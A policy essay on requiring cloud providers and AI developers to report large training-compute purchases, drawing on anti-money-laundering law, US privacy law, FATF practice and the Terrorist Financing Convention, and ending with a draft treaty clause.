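| Provider | Larkfield | Moss End | Penhallow | Provider's total |
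|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company A | 3.0 | 3.0 | – | 6.0 |
| Cloud company B | 2.0 | – | – | 2.0 |
| Cloud company C | – | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| All three | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 11.3 |

Together, the companies have used 1.13 × 10^26 operations, so the investor is above the full reporting threshold. About 37,000 H100s would perform that many operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

Without aggregation, the office receives four short records about what seem to be three unrelated companies. The largest is for 3 × 10^25 operations. Moss End's account with C is too small for a record, so the office doesn't know about it.

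If each provider combines accounts by beneficial owner, A files a record for 6 × 10^25 and B files one for 2 × 10^25. C now adds Moss End's small account to Penhallow's and files a record for 3.3 × 10^25. No provider's total reaches 10^26, so none owes a full report. But the same investor appears in all three records, and an official who compared them would see the connection.

Pooling the records across providers makes that comparison routine. The office adds them up under the investor's name, gets 1.13 × 10^26 and asks the investor for the full report. It needs the owner's name to do this, because if it pooled by company name alone, its highest total would be Larkfield's 5 × 10^25 and it would have no reason to contact anyone.

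The office also has to avoid counting the same chips twice. If B rents its chips from A and resells them to Larkfield, both providers might report the same use. FinCEN had this problem with the two sister banks, which both technically owed a report on the same deposit. It let either bank file, as long as the other knew about the filing. The filing bank had to write "Affiliate Transaction(s)" on the form. A compute record could identify the cluster and the dates, which would let the office spot duplicates.

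A company may also spell its name differently on two contracts, so the form should ask for a registration number or a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that many financial regulators already use. Competition and privacy law may limit what providers can tell one another, which is a good reason to send the records to a public office instead of a shared industry database.

Even with a perfect total, the office could not tell whether the three companies were training one model. They might be working on weather forecasts, drug discovery and a chatbot. To judge whether they were working together, it would have to know something about how the chips in different places were connected.

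### Why large training runs favour one site

Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it at once, each on a different batch of text. After every batch, the copies combine their updates so that they stay identical. Each copy is also spread over many chips, which exchange data with each other far more often than the copies do. Developers therefore prefer to put the chips in one building with very fast connections.

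A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 200 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. If two sites had to exchange that much data after every batch, and each batch took ten seconds, they would need a connection of about 160 gigabits per second to keep up. Over a one-gigabit-per-second line, each exchange would take nearly half an hour, and the chips would be idle for almost all of it.

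The largest companies can afford such connections. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres at once. That November, Microsoft announced that it had linked data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 700 miles apart, with dedicated fibre so they could work on the same training job. Distance is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a company with its own network, although a regulator can learn of these links from construction plans and supply contracts.

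Researchers have also reduced how much data the sites have to exchange, mainly by letting each site work alone for longer before combining results. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines spread over three continents. The chips spent between 83% and 96% of their time computing, depending on how far apart they were. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles and colleagues at Google tested a similar method on models of up to 10 billion parameters. They found that combining results less often reduced quality by less as the models grew. However, they ran these tests inside data centres and only calculated how slower connections would affect training time.

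Prime Intellect followed in May 2025 with INTELLECT-2, which used scattered machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. This kind of training is easier to spread out, because many of the chips only generate answers and don't need constant updates. The largest model that anyone has openly pretrained on scattered machines is probably Covenant-72B, from March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over ordinary internet connections. Its developers reported that the chips were computing about 94% of the time.

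These runs are still small. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B needed

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

which is about a two-hundredth of 10^26. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading ones, but that they were growing by around 20 times a year, compared with five for the leaders. If both rates continued, the two would meet in about five years. That is a big assumption, since volunteers and start-ups may not be able to find enough chips.

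### What a linked-sites rule should count

The technical limit still helps a regulator looking for runs of 10^26 operations. Anyone training at that scale is likely to use a few large sites with fast links between them, and such sites are hard to hide from the companies that build and supply them.

It helps much less with BIS's November 2026 rule, which has a far lower threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could do all the computation for Covenant-72B in about 18 days. So developers have already spread a training run of the size relevant to this rule across distant sites with little loss of efficiency.

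BIS adds up compute across sites only if the sites are networked to work "as a unified whole", and Morrison Foerster notes that this includes digital links. On a broad reading, all of a large cloud company's data centres might count as one, since they share a network and customers' work moves between them. On a narrow reading, two independent data centres that exchange results every few minutes over the public internet would be counted separately, even if they were training the same model.

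A better rule would add up all the computing power that a customer controls, at any site and with any provider. A fast connection between two sites would then be evidence that they were working on the same model, but the regulator would not need to find one before counting the sites together.

In the example, the office could ask A and C whether Larkfield's and Penhallow's clusters regularly exchange large files. If they do, the investor needs to explain why two supposedly separate businesses share so much data. There might be an innocent reason, such as a common backup system. If the clusters exchange nothing, they are probably not training one model, but the investor has still passed the threshold and must file the report.

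## Privacy, trade secrets and protection for those who report

If an American official asked two cloud companies whether their customers' clusters were exchanging files, the companies might have to refuse. Federal law generally forbids a cloud company to give the government its customers' records without legal process, and the companies' contracts probably promise confidentiality too. Banks also owed their customers secrecy, and governments had to override that duty before banks could safely report anyone.

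### What freed banks to report

Article 18 of the Convention requires states only to consider protecting banks that report suspicions in good faith. In the Centre for International Law's text, this protection would let banks report "without fear of assuming criminal or civil liability" for breaking a rule on disclosure. A bank would be protected even if its suspicion turned out to be wrong, unless it had invented the suspicion to harm a customer. The protection covers breaches of secrecy, so it might not stop a customer from suing for defamation.

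Since 1992, American law has shielded banks from liability both for reporting a possible violation and for not telling the customer. A federal appeals court in New York held in 1999 that the bank doesn't have to show good faith, because the statute doesn't mention it. Another appeals court had required a good-faith suspicion two years earlier. A compute statute should specify in advance whether immunity requires good faith. A provider that files a required report on a large purchase should have full immunity, because it has no choice about filing. A good-faith condition makes sense only for reports that depend on the provider's judgment.

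The ban on telling customers that they have been reported keeps them from destroying evidence or moving money, and it protects clerks who report dangerous customers. In the United States, the ban applies to officials as well as banks, and deliberately breaking it can bring up to five years in prison.

Article 12 of the Convention bars states from refusing each other's requests for legal assistance on the ground of bank secrecy. It doesn't mention trade secrets or a cloud company's duty of confidentiality, so a treaty on compute would need a separate clause to cover them.

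### Why bank records are open to the state

American bankers argued that the Bank Secrecy Act violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the duty to keep records and report large cash transactions by six votes to three. It held that the reports did not violate the banks' rights. The depositors who had joined the case could not challenge the reports because they had not shown that they made transactions large enough to trigger one. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

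Two years later Powell wrote the opinion in United States v. Miller. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had used defective subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from two banks. The Court held that Miller could not object, because the papers were the banks' business records and he had given the banks the information voluntarily. A customer who shares information with a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass it on to the government.

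Congress disliked the result and passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978, which generally requires federal agencies to notify a customer before they obtain bank records. But the act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, and it exempts reports that other laws require. A similar statute would not protect a company that buys $140 million of compute.

### Carpenter and the cloud bill

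In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court declined to extend Miller to location data held by phone companies. Investigators had obtained 127 days of this data on Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that they needed one, because the data gave a detailed record of a person's movements and the phone produced it automatically, without any real choice by its owner. The Court called its decision narrow and left Miller in place.

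Cloud bills resemble the deposit slips in Miller. The provider creates them for its own business, the customer expects the provider's staff to read them, and a total of chip-hours doesn't reveal where anyone has been. A company that rents 32,000 chips has also negotiated the contract, probably with lawyers, so its disclosure is much more deliberate than the automatic kind that concerned the Court in Carpenter. Shultz is an even closer precedent, because it upheld a standing requirement to report every transaction above a fixed size.

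The case against disclosure is stronger for the provider's other records. Logs that record power and memory use every second build up automatically for months, much like phone location data, and could reveal how a developer trains its models. Log-in addresses can show when and where individual employees work. Few AI developers can avoid renting compute, just as few people can avoid carrying a phone. Providers also have rights. In January 2019 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked a city law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to hand over host data every month, because the companies were likely to show that it violated the Fourth Amendment.

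A court would probably accept a short report of a corporate customer's name and total purchases, especially if Congress had required it and the threshold was high. It might not accept a continuous feed of logs. Drafters can largely avoid this risk by limiting the routine report to billing data and requiring officials to get a court order for anything more detailed.

### What a cloud company may volunteer

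The Constitution sets only a minimum, and Congress has given cloud customers more protection than bank customers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers any company that provides a "remote computing service" to the public, which on its face includes renting out chips. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, such a company may not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications to anyone, or customer records to the government, unless an exception applies. According to the Code's amendment history, Congress added the clause on records in 2001 through the USA PATRIOT Act, which also made banks tell the government more about their customers.

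| What officials want | How they can usually obtain it |
|---|---|
| Name, address, log-in times, type of service and means of payment | A subpoena |
| Detailed usage records, probably including chip-hours | A court order based on specific facts |
| Stored files, such as code and training data | A warrant |

A provider may volunteer records in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but a 90-day training run would rarely qualify. It may also volunteer them to protect its own rights or property, for example if a customer has defrauded it. The restriction on records applies only when the recipient is an American governmental entity. Under this statute alone, a cloud company could give a customer's billing records to a competitor, and probably to a foreign government, but not to the Commerce Department.

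The exception for customer consent is more promising. A provider could include a clause in every large contract allowing it to report the total. Customers might argue that consent isn't genuine if every provider has to demand it, so an explicit exception in the statute would be safer. Congress has already created one for reports of child sexual abuse material.

The act doesn't restrict companies that sell chips outright, because they provide goods instead of a computing service. It also doesn't stop developers from reporting their own training runs. A government could therefore avoid the act's restrictions by putting the reporting duty on developers, as the EU does, but it would lose the provider's independent check.

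### The Cloud Security Act

The Cloud Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department if they suspect that customers associated with American adversaries are misusing their services (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, announced the bill on 26 June 2026. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need".

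The protection consists of new exceptions to the Stored Communications Act (SCA). The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) lists amendments to the SCA's exceptions for both content and records, so a report might include a customer's files as well as its billing records. The SCA already bars lawsuits against providers that disclose information under one of its authorisations, and a new exception should carry the same immunity.

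An earlier draft by Gottheimer, dated 11 January, took the opposite approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) would have required American providers to verify their foreign customers. If an entity linked to a listed foreign country used the service, the provider would have had to give the verification to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to write the rules.

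The bill's two versions have caused some confusion. Moolenaar said in June that the bill would "require" companies to verify their users, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also described it as a customer-identification rule. Both descriptions match the January draft, but the June bill's official title mentions only "exceptions for notifications" to the government.

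The Cloud Security Act was introduced on 30 June as H.R. 9546 and sent to the Judiciary Committee, according to the House record. It does not appear to have advanced since. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Cloud Security Act would be more useful if the Remote Access Security Act also became law, because export rules could then cover chips rented inside the United States.

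### A permission or a duty

Under current law, the cloud company that suspended Tamarin Logic probably could not have told the Commerce Department why. The Cloud Security Act would let it do so if the second company seemed to be linked to an adversary, but would not require it to, as a reporting duty would.

A provider that is allowed but not required to report suspicious customers has good commercial reasons to stay silent. It could lose a large customer by reporting, and other customers might leave if they heard about it. If every provider has to report, none gains business by promising discretion. Officials can infer little from a lack of reports when reporting is optional, but when it is required, they can infer that either no provider saw grounds for a report or one broke the law.

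Permitting providers to report, rather than requiring them to, has some advantages. Providers that face no fine for silence have less reason to flood the government with weak suspicions, which was the problem in Takáts's model of banks. Truly voluntary reports also raise fewer constitutional questions than mandatory ones, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and not private companies.

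Congress requires providers to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, and a pending Senate bill, the *Cooper Davis and Devin Norring Act* (2025), would require them to report certain drug offences. Both duties cover conduct that is already illegal. Allowing providers to report suspected misuse cannot replace requiring them to report compute purchases above a threshold, because most large customers would give them no grounds for suspicion.

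### Objections to the 2024 proposal

When the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed reports on foreign customers who trained certain large models, civil-liberties groups and industry warned that the proposal could conflict with the Stored Communications Act. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that providers covered by the Act would have to violate it to comply. The trade groups SIIA (2024) and BSA also warned of a conflict, as did an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. BSA also wanted clearer definitions and thresholds for the AI reports.

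The department could have replied that the emergency-powers law behind the proposal protects people who act in good faith under its regulations, which might have shielded a provider from a customer's lawsuit. But it's doubtful that such a general clause overrides a specific ban, and no court had to decide because the rule apparently never took effect. The objection is persuasive against a regulation that relies on emergency powers, but it would have little force against a statute in which Congress created both the duty and a matching exception to the ban.

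Other objections concerned privacy, trade secrets and American surveillance, and a high reporting threshold answers some of them better than others.

**Personal privacy.** The Consumer Choice Center (2024), a consumer advocacy group, argued that notifying the government without a judge's order or any suspicion of crime would violate the Fourth Amendment and the right to due process. It added that police can already use subpoenas and warrants. Shultz substantially answers the constitutional claim, and a subpoena helps only when officials know whom to ask about. But the objection is stronger against the proposal's identification rules, which would have covered a foreign student with one small server. At 10^26 operations, almost every customer is a company, so the remaining personal information is mostly about owners, directors and employees. The reporting form can leave out their passport numbers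 and log-in histories.

Reporting large purchases of computing power could expose trade secrets, and a high threshold makes this problem worse because the developers above it have the most valuable secrets. A competitor who saw a report that a company had started a 90-day run on 32,500 chips could work out roughly how much the company was spending and when a new model might be ready. The 2024 proposal would also have collected details of how the customer protected its model from theft, which could help a thief. It is already a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets, but punishment can't make the information secret again. In 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports leaked by a Treasury official, who received six months in prison.

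**Foreign customers' fear of surveillance.** Many Europeans still resent the bulk surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Allison and Triolo noted that the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps American courts obtain data held abroad, also caused a backlash in France. A group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American reporting plans raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suspected that the French start-up Mistral AI had influenced this pushback, but thought the concerns were understandable.

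American officials could reply that the rule would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies, and that most of the important developers in friendly democracies had already agreed to share information about their training. But sharing information voluntarily is different from being reported by a supplier. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, warned that law-abiding foreign customers might switch to other countries' clouds. The largest customers would struggle to switch because five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, but smaller ones could leave.

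Providers try to reassure these customers with encryption. In *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, points to technical controls that prevent anyone, including AWS, from accessing a customer's data. But AWS has to know how many chips to bill for, so encryption can't hide the figure a compute report would contain. Daskal, a national-security lawyer, proposes writing into law a Justice Department policy meant to leave businesses more control over their data. A compute rule could follow the same principle by having officials question the customer before its provider, unless they had reason to expect a cover-up.

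### What each safeguard costs

Reporting total computing use instead of content is the easiest safeguard to adopt, since providers already have the billing records. The office would learn that a customer had used 10^26 operations to train something, but would have to ask whether it was a chatbot or a model for designing proteins.

A drafter could protect trade secrets further by having providers report a range instead of an exact total, but this makes split purchases harder to detect. If four providers each report between 1 and 3 × 10^25 operations, the customer's total is somewhere between 4 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, so the office can't tell whether it has passed 10^26.

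High thresholds have a similar drawback unless a central office also receives short records of medium-sized purchases. The office could store those records under a code instead of the buyer's name, and let officials look up the name only when the buyer's combined purchases passed the full threshold. A separate team would have to hold the key that links codes to names, and each buyer would have to keep the same code across providers.

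Limiting how compute reports may be used would stop them from becoming a general source of commercial intelligence. Under Article 12 of the Convention, a state that receives evidence from another state may use it only for the proceedings named in its request, unless the sending state agrees to other uses. A compute law could similarly bar the office that receives the reports from sharing them with tax inspectors or trade negotiators. An official would eventually find evidence of an unrelated crime and be unable to pass it on, so the law should let a judge make exceptions.

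Deleting records early limits the damage from a leak, but a model can cause harm years after its training. The 2024 proposal's two-year limit on keeping identity records could run out while people are still using the model. The office could keep the customer's name and purchase total for longer and delete log-in addresses after a few months.

Which office receives the reports matters most to foreign customers. Gottheimer's January draft would have sent information straight to the intelligence agencies, which is what these customers fear most. The Commerce Department would alarm them less, but it also promotes American exports, so a French developer might reasonably worry about who would see its figures. A separate office modelled on a financial intelligence unit could check the reports and pass on only those that needed action. This would take time and require staff who understood AI training.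 It would also put every developer's figures in one place, so the law should exempt them from public-records requests and require the office to log every search.

Cryptography can hide the individual figures and still prove the total. Take the investor from the last section, whose companies used 60, 20 and 33 units of compute at three providers, where a unit is 10^24 operations. Each provider gives the office a sealed value

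C = g^x × h^r

where x is the provider's total, r is a random number that it shares with the investor, and g and h are public numbers. The calculation uses only remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work back from C to x. Multiplying the three sealed values adds up the exponents:

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^(60 + 20 + 33) × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) = g^113 × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

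The investor then gives the office the total, 113, and the sum of the random numbers. If these two numbers reproduce the product, the office knows that the total is correct without seeing how the investor divided it. A further proof could show that the total exceeds the reporting threshold of 100 units without revealing the total.

The method works only if the office has every provider's value. If the investor left out the third provider, the other two values would add up correctly to 80 units and the office would not notice the omission. So providers would still have to tell the office who their customers were, even if they sealed the amounts.

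Proving anything about the work itself is harder. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that confidential computing, which processes data in protected areas of a chip where the machine's owner can't read it, might one day let a customer prove which safety tests it ran without revealing the model. The technique needs more research. An attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extracted secrets from several such systems using cheap equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a data-centre operator always has.

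### Whether to tell the customer

A ban on tipping off the customer would achieve almost nothing for a routine threshold report, because the customer knows the threshold, receives the bill and can calculate the total with the government's published conversion table. American law doesn't keep cash reports secret from the customer either. The casino told Ratzlaf about the report before he paid, and car dealers who report a large cash payment must send the customer a written statement by January 31 of the following year.

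Because the reporting rule itself is public, keeping individual reports secret wouldn't stop customers from using what they learn to split their payments, as Ratzlaf did. Giving customers a copy of the report also improves the data, because they can point out that the provider counted an unrelated company's chips or assumed too high a utilisation. It also means the provider doesn't have to deceive one of its largest clients.

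Secrecy is more useful for a suspicion report, because a customer who learned that officials were looking into a false declaration could copy its partly trained model to another provider within hours. The provider could still question the customer about a mismatch, as banks can. The two reports should go on separate forms, so that a provider can give the customer a copy of one without hinting that the other exists.

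A permanent ban on telling customers that they have been reported would leave an innocent customer unable to correct a false suspicion. *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) addresses a similar problem with court orders that stop cloud companies from telling customers about demands for their data. It proposes that customers appoint an independent "data proxy" in advance to protect their interests when they can't act for themselves. A large compute customer could easily afford one. The law could also end the secrecy after 90 days, long enough to cover most of a typical large training run, unless a judge extended it.

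## Turning a national duty into an international one

The second company in the Tamarin Logic example could take its saved model to a data centre in a country with no reporting law, and the new provider would not have to report it. Banking has the same gap, because a customer turned away by a careful bank can look for a country where banks ask fewer questions. The duty to ask therefore works best when every country imposes it. The Terrorist Financing Convention offered a way to achieve that, but hardly any states joined at first.

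### From four parties to 191

The Convention opened for signature on 10 January 2000 and needed 22 parties to enter into force. Just before the September 11 attacks, just over 40 states had signed it but only four had ratified it: Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan. Ratifications then rose quickly, according to the dates in the Dutch government's treaty database. The table's 2003 count comes from the IMF and its latest count from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

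| Date | Parties |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2001 | 4 |
| 31 December 2001 | 16 |
| 11 March 2002 | 22 |
| 30 April 2003 | 80 |
| Latest count | 191 |

The treaty's text did not change, so the rise must be due to the attacks and to what governments did after them. On 28 September 2001 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state without waiting for ratification. The resolution ordered states to make terrorist financing a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. It also urged them to join the Convention, and it set up a committee to monitor their progress. The Council had asked for some of the same things in 1999, but as the IMF notes, that resolution was not binding.

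Banks' duties to identify customers and report suspicions spread mainly through FATF, as Resolution 1373 did not specifically order states to impose them. FATF's special recommendations of October 2001 also told countries to ratify the Convention immediately. FATF asked every country to assess itself against the new standards, and more than 120 had responded by September 2002, although FATF still had only 31 members in April 2003. In November 2002 the IMF added the standards to its own country assessments for a trial period, which gave governments outside FATF another reason to take them seriously.

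The drafter of a compute duty can't count on a similar sequence. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a binding resolution. A disaster caused by an AI model might lead them to agree, as September 11 did, but reporting would then start too late to help prevent that disaster.

### How FATF puts pressure on governments

FATF can publicly list countries that fall short of its standards, but it cannot fine them. The process starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries examine a government's laws and how well they work. If the experts find serious gaps, FATF can put the country on its public "grey list" while the government carries out an agreed plan to fix them. FATF puts the worst cases on a blacklist and asks other countries to check transactions with those countries more carefully or to take countermeasures,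 such as barring new relationships with their banks.

On 30 October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and left Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the blacklist. FinCEN then told American banks to consider FATF's position on these countries when reviewing their risk policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A listing can therefore affect a company that has done nothing wrong, because a foreign bank may ask it more questions or turn it away. FATF also warned Vietnam about slow reform, Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

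In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argued that governments comply because of this market pressure. Banks and investors learn from the list that a country is risky and may restrict its access to capital, which gives its government a reason to change its laws.

Researchers disagree about whether gray-listing changes capital flows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and used a statistical model to control for other differences between countries. It estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $40 billion a quarter, that is a fall of about $500 million to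 $1 billion. The effect on outflows was smaller and less certain.

By contrast, the conference draft *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment, such as purchases of shares and bonds. Both results could be right. A bank that processes payments has to justify its customers to a supervisor, while a bond investor may have known about the country's problems for years.

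FATF listing could change a country's laws and capital flows without reducing crime. *Greylisted and Red Flags*, which presents preliminary research by Insight Threat Intelligence, found that terrorism was still rising in listed countries three years later. FATF lists countries that already have problems, and terrorism might have risen faster without listing, so this doesn't establish that listing failed. But a government can get off the list by fixing its laws and institutions, and nobody has shown that these fixes make attacks less likely.

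FATF can press a state that has already joined the treaty, as it has with Iran. Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns* reports that FATF kept Iran on the blacklist a year after its accession in October 2025, partly because several of Iran's reservations to the relevant treaties conflicted with FATF's standards. Iran had also failed to complete most of a plan it agreed in 2016. The article also cites a Reuters investigation that found at least $2 billion worth of military equipment had entered Iran since January 2025. In 97% of the transactions Reuters reviewed, the parties settled without transferring currency, and pressure on banks does little to stop a government that can pay in other ways.

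### What the International Court of Justice decided

The Convention also lets states take one another to court. Ukraine sued Russia on 16 January 2017 over support for armed groups in eastern Ukraine, and the International Court of Justice ruled on 31 January 2024. The judges found by 13 votes to two that Russia had broken Article 9, which requires a state to investigate when it learns that an alleged financier of terrorism may be on its territory. They rejected all of Ukraine's other claims under the Convention by ten votes to five, according to the Court's *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024).

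One of the rejected claims concerned Article 18. Russia argued that the article requires only a suitable set of regulations. The International Court of Justice (2024) held instead that "all practicable measures" means every reasonable and feasible step to prevent terrorist financing, including steps other than legislation. A state can breach the article without proof that terrorist financing took place, because the duty is to cooperate in prevention.

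Ukraine won this argument about the article's meaning but lost the claim. Its evidence about border control concerned weapons, which are not funds under the Convention. Ukraine also accused the Russian state of financing the groups as a matter of policy, but the Convention doesn't cover financing by a state. Finally, Ukraine had not identified specific preventive measures that Russia had failed to take against private fundraisers.

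The successful claim was more concrete. In August 2014 Ukraine sent Russia two diplomatic notes naming suspects and describing the accounts they used. Almost a year later, Russia had apparently failed even to identify several of the people. The Court contrasted this with FATF's 2019 finding that Russia generally answered requests for legal assistance within one to two months. It also used FATF's standard, which is not binding, to help interpret when the Convention requires a state to freeze funds.

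Ukraine and Russia disagreed about how often Russia had helped Ukraine's investigators. Ukraine counted 91 requests between 2014 and 2020, of which Russia had carried out 29. Russia counted 814 requests and said it had fully carried out 777. The Court could not verify either claim. A compute treaty could avoid this kind of dispute with a shared register of each request and reply.

The Court declared that Russia had broken Article 9 and still had to investigate properly supported allegations. It refused Ukraine's requests for compensation and guarantees against repetition. That is a modest result for seven years of litigation. Some states, including the United States and China, can't be sued this way because they opted out of the Convention's court procedure when they joined. Both would probably do the same with a treaty on compute.

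### Few sellers and rival governments

An international duty would need the cooperation of fewer countries for compute than for money. Criminals can use any of thousands of banks, so FATF needs nearly every country to cooperate. But only a handful of companies design the leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes most of them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. If the few governments with authority over these firms agreed on a duty, it would cover most of the industry.

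A chip seller can also refuse to supply a data centre that won't report its customers. This threat remains effective because a data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. Replacing a shipment of 30,000 chips is also harder than settling a debt by barter, although smugglers have clearly moved large numbers of chips.

The threat to refuse supply weakens as China makes more of its own chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so together they would equal roughly 480,000 H100s, or 3% to 4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,500 H100s, so if Huawei met its target, one year's production would be enough for about 15 such runs at once. No American, Dutch or Taiwanese company could prevent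 those runs by refusing supply.

Rivalry between the United States and China also makes reports harder to share. When one country tells another about a terrorist's bank account, it usually gives away none of its own secrets. But if the United States reported that an American developer had begun a run of 10^27 operations, Beijing would learn how far ahead the developer is, and Washington would learn the same from a Chinese report. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes cooperation even less likely, because it singles out companies with Chinese headquarters.

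The states would also have to agree on what to prevent. The Convention's parties at least agreed that financing a bombing was a crime, but governments disagree about whether anyone should restrict large training runs. A realistic treaty might therefore create only the narrower offence of lying about such runs.

Finally, governments are customers too. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies rent cloud services from the same companies as everyone else, and some governments pay for national AI data centres. If a compute treaty left out states' own activities, as the Convention does, a government could move its most dangerous project into a ministry. But no major military is likely to let a cloud company describe its secret work to an international body. A treaty could require each government to report one annual figure covering all its own large training runs, without describing their purpose.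 Other states would have trouble checking that figure, but a government that reported a false one would at least be breaking a specific promise.

### A compute clause modelled on Article 18

The clause below adapts Article 18(1)(b) and adds the counting rules from the earlier sections. It leaves the thresholds to an annex, which might start with 10^25 operations for a short record and 10^26 for a full report.

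Each state party shall require:

1. Companies that rent out AI chips to verify a customer's identity before its use passes the lower threshold, and to identify whoever controls the customer, pays for the chips or decides what runs on them.
2. The same companies to send a national office a short record when a customer passes the lower threshold within any 12 months, and a full report within 15 days when it passes the upper one. Customers under common control count as one.
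3. Developers that train models on their own chips to report their totals in the same way.
4. Companies that sell AI chips to report large deliveries.
5. Customers above the lower threshold to declare what they use the chips for, and providers to report promptly if they have reason to suspect that a declaration is false.
6. Companies to keep identity records and totals for at least five years.

Each state shall also protect companies from liability for disclosing information under these rules. National offices shall share totals when the same owner appears in more than one country.

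The following table compares this draft with the original, using the Centre for International Law's text of the Convention.

| Element of Article 18(1)(b) | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It binds financial institutions and related professions | Altered to cloud companies, chip sellers and developers with their own chips | Financial firms don't see how customers use chips |
| They must use "the most efficient measures available" | Dropped in favour of specific steps | Ukraine's case suggests that vague duties are hard to enforce |
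| They identify usual and occasional customers | Altered to customers near a threshold | Small customers pose little of the risk that the clause addresses |
| They identify anyone for whom a customer opens an account | Carried over, with payers and controllers named | A front company can sign the contract |
| They pay special attention to unusual transactions | Altered to a comparison with the customer's declaration | There is no settled idea of a normal training run |
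| They report transactions suspected of stemming from crime | Altered to suspected false declarations | The danger lies in the use of the chips, not the origin of the money |
| States consider banning unidentifiable account holders | Altered to a binding rule above the lower threshold | An anonymous customer makes the totals useless |
| States consider requiring proof of a company's existence and structure | Carried over, but binding | Cloud companies can ask for the same papers as banks |
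| States consider requiring reports of large transactions with no apparent purpose | Altered to a fixed threshold | Most large purchases have an obvious commercial purpose |
| States consider protecting those who report in good faith | Altered: good faith matters only for suspicion reports | A provider has no choice about a threshold report |
| States consider five years of record-keeping | Carried over, but binding | A model can cause harm long after its training |

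Fewer states would probably sign a compute treaty if it made the Convention's optional measures binding. States might accept binding measures more easily than they would have for banks, because the duty would fall on a few large companies in each country. A country with no large data centres would have very little to do.

National offices need to share their totals, as the earlier example of Larkfield, Moss End and Penhallow shows. Suppose the three companies' cloud providers are in the United States, Norway and Singapore. Together the companies used 1.13 × 10^26 operations, but the highest total in any one country was 6 × 10^25. No national office would ask the companies' investor for a full report unless it knew the totals from the other two countries.

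The annex also needs a faster amendment procedure than the Convention's. Under Article 23, a proposed addition to the Convention's list of older treaties fails if a third of the parties object within 180 days. Otherwise, it takes effect only after 22 parties have ratified it, and it binds only the parties that ratify. A compute threshold could be out of date by then. A better procedure would bind every party to a new threshold after 90 days unless that party objected.

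FATF can change its recommendations without such a procedure. At a plenary meeting in June 2026, it revised its recommendation on terrorist sanctions so that the sanctions would not block humanitarian aid (FATF, 2026). Its members could revise a compute threshold in much the same way, although each country would still have to change its own rules.

### Current proposals

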